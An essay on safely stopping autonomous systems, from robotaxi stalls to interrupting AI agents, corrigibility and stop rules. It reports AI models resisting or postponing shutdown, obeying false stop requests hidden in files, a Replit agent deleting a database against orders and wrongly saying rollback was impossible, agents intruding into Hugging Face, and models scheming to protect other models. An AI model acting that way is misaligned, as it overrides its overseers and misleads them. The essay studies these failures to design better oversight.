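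More assistants would shorten the queue, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. An operator could also reuse answers. Once an assistant has confirmed that a junction's lights are out, the next car there should not need the same confirmation, although it still has to assess the traffic itself.

Shared causes matter even when no queue forms. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in the road for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours of service. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour across the city, and a small recovery crew can deal with it. If the stops share a cause, the whole fleet stops together once every 1,000 hours, and a fire engine may find every route blocked. The total time lost is the same in both cases, so an operator that records only the average time each car spends stopped would see no difference. Virginia's data centres caused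 the same kind of problem when they all left the grid at once.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026).

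Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could get out safely. But some hesitated to open the doors because of the heavy traffic around them, according to a police officer cited by GDN Online. A passenger in a stopped car has to choose between staying in a traffic lane and walking across others. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some people were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

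Police in Wuhan blamed a "system failure", which does not identify the part that failed, and the cause was still under investigation the next day. Waymo's cars in San Francisco could still drive once someone answered their requests remotely. In Wuhan, the authorities had to send traffic police and company staff to the cars, so faster remote answers might not have helped.

### Rules for stopped cars

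California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how its cars will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. This includes moving a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable", which allows a car to stop in its lane when it cannot reach a safer place. The company must also explain how its cars will respond if they lose their communication link.

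Other provisions deal with cars that have already stopped. For robotaxis and other light vehicles, these have applied since 1 July:

- Remote staff must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- They must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.
- When an official declares an area off limits, the company must order its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

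The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, so it does not guarantee that a disabled car will be gone. The 30-second limit covers calls from officials. For requests from the cars themselves, the company has to describe its response times in the safety case it submits for a permit.

Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations. The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size when safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This helps against fleet-wide stops by limiting how many cars can fail together. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

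The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries has been drafting guidance on the same subject. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the requirements cover when a car must stop, but not how it gets there or what its final state must be. Under the proposal, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, though the manoeuvre can vary with the situation and the car's abilities.

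### Is stopping still the best default?

Operators can fairly reply that a car should not move when it does not understand its surroundings. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and the Cruise car did its worst avoidable harm when it misinterpreted the collision and moved. Stopping also gives a person time to assess the situation.

The argument for stopping is strongest for the first few seconds. A car stopped at a junction depends on other drivers to avoid it and on somebody to move it later, so each further minute there needs to be justified. The default should therefore include a time limit, after which the car cautiously tries to move to a better place if its sensors show a clear path, or the operator sends someone. The operator also needs to limit how many cars can wait in the road at once, and should stop sending out new ones before the fleet reaches that limit.

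Waymo changed its cars to need fewer confirmations. This reduces blockages but also removes a check that may have prevented some collisions. The 7,000 crossings are only modest evidence that the check is unnecessary. Even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95 per cent confidence. People had also confirmed some of those crossings, so not all of them show how the cars perform without the check. It would be more useful to know how often an assistant's answer changed what the car was about to do. If that almost never happened, the cars were blocking junctions for very little benefit.

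## Interrupting an AI agent mid-task: half-finished actions, rollback and safe points to stop

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that acts by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, edit files or move money. Switching the model off prevents further calls but does not reverse earlier ones. An agent that stops at a bad moment may leave a problem that nobody notices for weeks, whereas a robotaxi that stops in a bad place blocks the road in plain view.

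### An invoice, stopped at each step

Suppose an agent handles a supplier's invoice for $5,000. It gets a manager's approval, pays the invoice, fetches the receipt and records the payment in the company's accounts. If somebody stops it partway, a naive restart will repeat every step unless the invoice is recorded as paid.

| Stopped after | State of the world | What the naive restart does |
|---|---|---|
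| Approval | A manager has authorised a payment that nobody has made | Asks for a second approval, while the first may still be usable |
| Payment | The supplier has the money, but the accounts show the invoice as unpaid | Pays again |
| Receipt | The same, and the only proof of payment may be in the agent's working memory | Pays again |
| Recording | The invoice is paid and the accounts show it | Nothing |

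*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a double payment of this kind under a single approval, using LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

Stopping while the payment request is in progress is harder to deal with. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, describes the problem for any program whose request times out. It is unclear whether the server carried out the request and whether it is safe to send it again.

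The risk depends on the length of the gap between payment and recording. If the gap is two seconds in a ten-minute task, a stop at a random moment has a 1 in 300 chance of falling in it. A company that interrupted 3,000 such tasks a year would risk about ten double payments. The number could be higher, because agents often fail while waiting for an outside service, which is what this agent is doing in those two seconds.

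### Transactions, records of intent and keys

The simplest database remedy for half-finished work is an atomic transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. If the payment and the accounting entry were both changes to one database, an atomic transaction would ensure that an interruption couldn't leave one made without the other. But the payment happens in a bank's system, and the bank will not keep a transaction open while an agent looks for a receipt.

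Another remedy is to record each action before the agent takes it. For example, the agent's software saves "about to pay invoice 1042" and adds the outcome afterwards. If the software restarts and finds an entry with no outcome, it first checks the bank's records to see whether the payment went through.

The intermediate status, "started, outcome unknown", is essential. Wu and colleagues tested what happens without it, using 96 tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. In one version of each task, the software acted and then recorded the action as complete. In the other, it recorded completion first. They caused a failure between the two operations and restarted from the latest saved state. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 of the 96 tasks, and recording first did so in 93. Changing the order therefore does not remove the gap between the two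 operations, though these rates apply only to failures that fall within it.

The bank can also recognise repeated requests. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Paying is not naturally idempotent, so the sender attaches an idempotency key, a unique label for that payment. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result without moving more money.

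According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of the payment company's interface saves the first response and returns it to any later request with the same key. It rejects a repeat whose details have changed. But keys can be deleted after 24 hours, and once a key is deleted, Stripe treats a repeat as a new request. An agent interrupted on Friday and restarted on Monday could therefore pay twice even if it reuses the same key, unless it first checks whether the payment went through.

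Agents also make idempotency keys harder to use. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored agent writes its request afresh and may change it slightly, whereas developers usually assume that a retry will be identical to the original. Servers then treat the changed request as new, which can cause duplicate payments. The paper proposes recording irreversible effects outside the agent and checking that record when the agent is restored. For the invoice, ordinary code should create the key and save it with a record of the intended action before sending the request, so that the model cannot invent another key.

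### Sagas, and the step after which going back is worse

Some tasks are too long for a single transaction, because it would keep other users waiting for the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. For the invoice, it means withdrawing the approval or asking the supplier for a refund.

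A refund does not restore the original situation. The supplier may deduct a fee, take a month or refuse. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that undoing a step can itself fail, so it advises recording how to undo each step and making the undo steps safe to repeat. It also warns against simply restoring old data, which could overwrite changes others have made since.

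Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides the steps of a saga into three kinds. Designers can compensate for the early steps. A pivot step is the point of no return. The steps after it are retryable, so the software can repeat them until they succeed.

In the invoice task, the payment is the pivot. If the agent is interrupted before it, going back is safer, because withdrawing an approval takes almost no effort. After the payment, going forward is safer, because fetching a receipt and writing one accounting entry take seconds and are harmless to repeat if the entry has a unique reference. This is true even if the payment was a mistake, because without a record nobody will know to ask for the money back.

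Designers can lengthen the early part of the task by moving the pivot later. Microsoft advises putting irreversible steps after all the important checks. *Cordon* (2026) and *Atomix* (2026) describe systems that go further and hold an agent's external actions in a queue until the software has validated them together. If someone stops the agent before then, the software discards the queue and no compensation is needed. *Atomix* supports this approach with the example of a message that nobody can unsend, so compensation would come too late.

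Holding actions in a queue until the task is complete works well for emails sent at the end, but less well when a later step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent cannot fetch a receipt for a payment that is still queued, so it has to send the payment before the task is complete.

SagaLLM, an earlier system that applies sagas to agents, relies on the language model to work out how to undo, or compensate for, each action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may invent an undo step that does not exist. A compensating action such as a refund moves money, so it needs its own permission. The system described in *Agent libOS* (2026) records how reversible each action is but never compensates automatically, and it requires separate authorisation for any compensating action.

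Few agent systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6 per cent.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state, and rollback restores it. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints into three types:

- Framework checkpoints save the conversation, the agent's progress and its intermediate results.
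- Workspace checkpoints save the project's files.
- Machine checkpoints save a whole virtual computer, including its memory and running programs.

None of the three saves the state of the outside world, so a restored agent combines an old internal state with a bank account, mailbox and supplier list that have since changed. Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a rollback that works as designed can leave an unsafe state. The examples below apply them to the invoice.

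| Failure | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's notes say it has checked the invoice, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The notes say the amount is corrected, but the saved file still has the old amount |
| The outside world has changed | The supplier has closed the bank account in the saved instructions |
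| The agent acts differently the second time | It chooses another invoice but relies on the approval for the first |
| The rollback erases the record of an external action | The agent no longer knows that it has paid |

To measure how often these failures occur, they used 347 tasks from two sets of agent tests, covering command-line work, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table combines their results by type of checkpoint.

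| Failure | Framework (694 runs) | Workspace (694 runs) | Machine (347 runs) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something omitted | 90% | 78% | 0% | 67% |
| Parts from different moments | 0% | 70% | 0% | 28% |
| Outside world changed | 14% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Different action on repeating | 73% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| External action forgotten | 3% | 2% | 0.3% | 2% |

Saving the whole machine eliminated the first two failures, but the model could still make different choices and the outside world could still change. Workspace checkpoints often mixed states from different moments because the systems could restore files and the conversation separately.

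The high rates include many harmless failures, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, so they do not mean that two-thirds of rollbacks cause harm. They also restored a random checkpoint, whereas a user would often choose the latest. The 2 per cent for forgotten actions may be too low, because few of the test tasks did anything lasting outside the computer. An agent that pays invoices all day would have far more opportunities to forget a payment it had made.

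### When the user changes the plan

Many interruptions change the agent's instructions, and it then has to continue from a half-finished state. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. They gave six models an incomplete or mistaken request, then interrupted to add, correct or remove a condition. By default, the interruption came after 60 per cent of the steps the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run.

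When one detail was added, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23 per cent. Most successes came within the first ten of those actions. A harder test used up to three interruptions of mixed kinds.

| Model | No interruption | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
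| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

The scores rise because each message gives the agent information it needs, so the rise is not evidence that interruptions help. The models are also well behind the best available in December 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

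In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the website's form, so it compared the wrong journeys. In a successful run of the same task, the agent updated the form and recalculated the route before answering. An agent paying an invoice could make the same mistake if a manager corrected the bank account after the agent had filled in the payment form. After a correction, the agent therefore needs to check what is in the form before it continues.

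Work on the old plan can also continue after a new one replaces it. When the user intervenes, the server running the model may still be calculating or delivering earlier output. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that 170 tokens (pieces of text) from cancelled requests still reached the recipient across 18 trials.

The RETIRE system gives every plan a version number. When a new plan replaces an old one, the server first revokes the old version's authority. It checks the version number again on delivery and discards any late output from the old plan. The server then stops the old calculation at the next safe point, a boundary in the model's work where no further part of the old job has to start. The new plan reuses whatever completed work is still valid, and the server clears away the rest later.

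For one kind of long calculation, RETIRE cut the time needed to close off the old work from 3.2 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents, when 24 changes of plan arrived in three bursts. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and made progress on three of the nine final plans, while RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens and made progress on all nine.

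RETIRE leaves external actions to the software that runs the agent, so it cannot reverse a payment. But if every request to the payment tool carried its plan's version number, the tool could apply the same check and reject any request from a plan the user had already replaced.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin after he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

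Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live data. Removing that permission would have enforced the ban. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

The agent's wrong answer is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of what it can undo. Whoever runs the system should test the backups beforehand. Even a successful rollback would have restored only the database, so if the agent had emailed the 1,200 executives first, the emails would have stayed in their inboxes.

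Reversing an agent's work seems to be common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 business survey in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 per cent reported lost revenue from agent failures. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey, so the figures may not represent businesses in general.

### Where an agent can safely stop

A safe interruption point is a moment when stopping leaves nothing half-done that could cause harm. The invoice task suggests three conditions for such a point.

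The first condition is that a record outside the agent's memory lists every external effect. If the agent has paid an invoice but the accounts do not show it, the next person to look will think it is unpaid. If the outcome of an action is unknown, the condition is not met until someone finds out what happened.

The second is that the agent holds no lock or temporary permission. A lock reserves something, such as the invoice file, so that two people cannot change it at once. An agent that stops while holding a lock can block everyone else, so Microsoft suggests locks that expire. The manager's approval is a temporary permission, and if it is still valid after the agent stops, a restarted agent or an intruder could use it. An approval limited to one invoice, one amount and one day is much safer to leave behind, if the payment tool cancels it after use.

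The third is that someone else can take over using only what the agent has saved, which requires exact values. Across their runs, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on the moment or place, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. A note saying "pay the amount due now" may mean something different on Monday, so it should instead say something like "pay $5,000 to account 4471 by 12 December". Whoever takes over should still check that the account is correct.

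In the naive version of the invoice task, the only safe points to stop are before the approval and after the recording. A limited approval adds a third, just before the payment. A saved intention and an idempotency key make it much less dangerous to stop between the payment and the recording, because another person can look up the payment and finish the record. But that person has to notice the unfinished task, and the key prevents a duplicate payment only until it expires.

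As with the hold points at a refinery, something other than the agent needs to check that it has reached a safe point to stop. Ordinary software can confirm that the record exists and the locks are free. If the agent alone decides when it is safe to stop, a faulty agent may never report a safe point.

### Stop now, or at the next safe point?

One simple rule is to stop the agent immediately if the harm expected before it reaches the next safe point is greater than the harm of leaving the task half-finished.

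Suppose the agent has just paid the $5,000 and needs 20 seconds to fetch the receipt and record the payment. If it stops now, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will pay the invoice again. Recovering a duplicate costs $600 on average, including cases where the supplier never returns the money. Sorting out the records costs another $30 in staff time. Stopping now therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × $600 + $30 = $150.

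The alternative depends on why someone wants to stop the agent. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of harm in the next 20 seconds | Size of the harm | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the agent to do another task | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | Finish the record |
| An intruder may control the agent | 1 in 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Stop at once |
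| The same, but the agent can no longer make payments | 1 in 10 | $500 | $50 | Finish the record |

With $20,000 at risk, stopping at once is better if the chance of harm is above 0.75 per cent ($150 divided by $20,000). An idempotency key and a reliable record could reduce the cost of the half-finished state to the $30 of staff time, which would lower the threshold to 0.15 per cent. Better preparation for interruptions thus makes it reasonable to stop an agent on much weaker suspicion.

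The last row of the table shows that people can do more than stop the agent or let it continue. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other options: pausing the agent, referring the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying its action, deferring the action and rolling it back. Narrowing permissions is useful just after a payment, because the agent then needs only to read one receipt and write one entry.

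A short conventional program could also finish the job after the model has stopped, using the saved payment reference to fetch the receipt and make the entry. This resembles the automated car whose separate Safe Halt function stops it when the main driving software cannot. Such a program removes most of the reason to delay stopping the agent, but someone has to write and test one for each kind of task.

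The simple rule also leaves out the risk that the agent never reaches the safe point. Let *E* be the expected harm from continuing, *H* the harm of the half-finished state, and *q* the chance that the agent fails to reach the safe point and leaves the same half-finished state. The expected harm is *E* + *qH* from waiting and *H* from stopping at once, so stopping at once is better if *E* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of getting stuck, the limit on *E* in the example falls from $150 to $90. A deadline enforced by software outside the model limits the wait.

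Few people could estimate these quantities during an emergency. Designers can estimate in advance how much harm stopping after each step would do, so that whoever has the authority to stop the agent has to judge only how dangerous it is to continue. That judgement is least reliable when the agent is under suspicion, because it might do something nobody has thought of in the remaining 20 seconds. For the invoice, it is then better to stop at once by default, because the likely cost of a duplicate payment is known and modest. An agent running a chemical reactor would need a different default, because stopping it halfway through a cooling sequence could be worse than letting it finish.

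## Who decides when an AI agent may be stopped

An agent halfway through a reactor's cooling sequence may have better information than anyone else about what would happen if it stopped. But if it is allowed to delay a stop for that reason, it can give the same reason every time. Unlike a shutdown valve, an agent pursuing a goal can usually make more progress toward it by continuing.

The agent's warnings also become hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 of every 200 stops involve a faulty agent, which always warns that stopping will cause serious harm. Sound agents give the same warning only when it is true, which is in 19 of the other 190 stops. About a third of the warnings would then come from faulty agents.

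### Safe interruptibility

An agent could learn during training to resist being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and people who interrupt it change the rewards it receives. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors. Another agent might learn to disable the stop button.

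In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with one the designers have set, such as stopping all movement. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as it would with no further interruptions. It should then neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

Two standard learning methods differ in this respect. Both estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

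- Q-learning: reward + *g* × the estimate for the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + *g* × the estimate for the next action actually taken

Here *g* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, the forced action is worth 0, and people interrupt half the time. Q-learning uses 1 in every update, so the interruptions do not affect what it learns. Sarsa uses 0 after each interruption, which lowers its average to 0.5, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

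The proof requires the agent to keep exploring every situation, so the probability of interruption can only approach certainty gradually. It is also unclear whether the same correction works for methods that adjust behaviour directly without estimating values, which include much of the reinforcement learning used for language models.

A larger limitation is that the result does not guarantee that an interruption leaves the world in a safe state. It holds for any forced action, including one that makes the robot drop a box on someone's foot. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a stop, for example by reaching a safe point first. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled stops, for which an agent should limit the harm to its current tasks, may need "a completely different solution".

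### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pose a broader problem. They call an agent corrigible if it lets its programmers change it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. The agent must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new agents.

They study a simple version in which the agent has a shutdown button and tries to maximise a score. If shutting down scores less than working, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the button. If it scores more, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. An apparent solution is to add a correction to the shutdown score:

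correction = expected score from working if nobody presses the button − expected score from shutting down if somebody does

The two outcomes are then worth the same, so the agent should be indifferent between them. But this correction creates new problems. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it scores 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent scores 10. The correction then raises the shutdown score to 10 as well, so the agent prefers to build the arm.

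An indifferent agent also has no reason to make even a slight sacrifice to ensure that the machines it controls obey a shutdown command, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses in the shutdown case.

Soares and colleagues assume in their analysis that someone has already specified what a safe shutdown is, and they call that assumption unrealistic. If an agent is constructing a building, stopping its heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby. Dismantling the unfinished work could require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. People therefore need to define the safe state even for a fully cooperative agent.

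In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that existing arguments show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. A person's request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people's wishes should take it seriously. This is plausible if the agent's training has mostly worked, but people also need to be able to stop an agent whose training has failed.

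Thorstad also objects that some remedies reduce performance. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two moves to five. Ordinary agents often learn to press it to collect more coins, while agents trained this way choose at random between the short game and the long one. The lost performance matters less if something else can take over the work when the agent stops.

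### What models do when told to stop

In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, researchers asked 13 models to solve maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by making the instructions clearer. Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophes, because continuing to solve maths problems harmed nobody.

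*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recorded software work. The 63,000 tests covered 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. Across the three sets of recordings, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of tests.

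The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests before adding the signature check. In another test, they hid 32 false stop requests in files and database results that each model read while working. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
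| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an intruder if it has no way to check who is asking. The signature check helped most models but did not remove the underlying conflict. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In the recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request.

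Some failures were probably mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could label in the same recordings, a model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Stopping was not dangerous in these tasks, so the tests do not show how well a model would judge a real conflict between obeying and preventing harm. Even a 1 per cent failure rate is too high for an emergency stop, so the stop has to work without the model's cooperation.

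### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The EU has postponed this requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that such requirements rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state.

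California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The second requirement would have addressed the harm that stopping a model could do to people who depended on it, but considering that risk is a weaker duty than providing a replacement.

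An international group of experts gave more practical advice after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They recommended building stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Operators should be able to slow, pause or isolate an agent as well as end it. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should also reverse its effects when necessary. That may be impossible once a patient has received a drug, so the hospital would need to treat the patient, a form of compensation, instead of rolling the action back.

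Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires its own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that orders drugs would have to leave an order unplaced if it lost permission to place it. That is the right rule for the agent, but the hospital still has to make sure the patient gets the drug.

Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules and guidance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

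A rule that lets someone stop a system does not ensure that they will. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. An agent's errors are usually harder to see than a trapped man, so an organisation should name someone on every shift whose job is to watch for them and act.

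People other than an agent's operator can sometimes stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A hospital's pharmacy system could similarly reject an agent's orders even if nobody could reach the agent.

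### Three positions on a hospital's drug orders

Suppose an agent changes prescriptions on doctors' instructions and sends the orders to the pharmacy. It makes 300 changes an hour, and each takes two minutes, so on average ten are in progress at any moment. In two of the ten, it has cancelled a patient's old drug but not yet ordered the new one. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

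Some people would require the agent to stop immediately and unconditionally. The agent then has no opportunity to argue, and the hospital can test the control by using it. But an immediate stop leaves two patients without a drug they need. Staff may have hours to notice a missing antibiotic, but they have only minutes to notice missing noradrenaline. If the agent placed each new order before cancelling the old one, a stop could instead leave a patient on both drugs, which could cause dangerous bleeding if both are blood thinners.

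A second position allows a short, fixed wind-down that software outside the agent enforces. The agent gets two minutes to finish its open changes, and then the software cuts off its access. If the agent could do anything in that time, an intruder controlling it could place ten harmful orders at the agent's normal speed and probably many more at full speed. When the stop begins, the software should therefore save the list of open changes and the doctors' instructions for each, and reject anything else.

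That limits the risk to ten patients and to orders that a doctor has already approved. The agent must not be able to extend the two minutes, because it could then postpone the stop indefinitely by repeating the request. The overseer should be able to skip the wind-down if they suspect an intruder or a serious fault.

Under either rule, the hospital still has 300 changes an hour to make. The third position therefore requires another system or group of people to continue the service. If five pharmacists are on duty and each can make 20 changes an hour, together they can make 100, and the backlog grows by 200 an hour.

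A workable replacement would be fail-soft, continuing existing prescriptions, processing urgent changes first and postponing the rest. But an unchanged prescription can become dangerous, for example if a patient's kidneys begin to fail and the usual dose builds up in the blood. The arrangement is therefore safe only for a limited time, and pharmacists need to review the highest-risk patients before that time runs out.

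The hospital needs a replacement whichever way it stops the agent. Once it has one, it can wind the agent down for routine stops, such as software updates, and cut it off immediately when someone suspects a fault.

### Separating advice from the power to refuse

A fallback that people have approved in advance lets the hospital use the agent's knowledge without letting the agent veto a stop. Before the agent starts work, doctors and pharmacists decide which services must continue and who or what will provide them. While the agent runs, ordinary software records the agent's unfinished changes and any warnings the agent gives about them. When the overseer orders a stop, the control software withdraws the agent's access and starts the fallback.

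The pharmacists then use the agent's warnings to decide which patients to check first. If the agent warns that a patient has no blood thinner, someone checks that patient, but the agent stays stopped. A true warning is as useful as it would have been if the agent could refuse to stop, while a false one takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time without letting the agent run any longer.

This separation can fail if the warnings influence the decision to stop. An overseer who reads that ten patients will suffer may hesitate, even though the agent has no formal power to refuse. For emergency stops, the system could show the warnings only after it has withdrawn the agent's access. The overseer would then decide without some relevant information, which is acceptable only if the fallback can protect patients in the meantime.

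The fallback can also share the agent's faults. If pharmacists rely on a patient list that a faulty agent has been editing, they may repeat its errors. They need a record that the agent can't change, such as the doctors' signed prescriptions. Like a pacemaker's backup circuit, the fallback must suit the patients who depend on it most. The hospital also has to test it, because pharmacists who have not processed orders by hand for a year may be much slower than the plan assumes.

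Using another AI model as the fallback or overseer adds the risk that it will try to prevent the first model from being shut down. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports research in which models used deception to try to do this. A conventional program or a person in that role would avoid this common cause of failure.

Stopping an agent may also fail to stop work it has passed to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls for systems that track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can interrupt those too. If a hospital's agent has asked a supplier's agent to send a drug, withdrawing the hospital agent's access to the pharmacy will not cancel the delivery.

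Finally, some work may be too fast or complicated for any available fallback to handle. In practice, the agent then has a veto over being stopped, because stopping it would do too much harm. This needs to be dealt with before the agent takes over, by limiting its job to what others could keep going at a reduced level.

### Resuming after a mistaken stop

Overseers will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly, perhaps because of a false alarm or a forged request. Like a false trip at a refinery, a mistaken stop causes problems of its own, and restarting can add to them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want procedures for resuming safely as well as means of stopping. In their proposal for automatic halts, full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

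The agent's assurance that nothing was wrong is not enough to end a stop, for the same reason that the agent cannot veto one. Someone else should establish what triggered the stop and whether the agent did anything improper. Its access should stay withdrawn until then, and any unused approvals should be cancelled.

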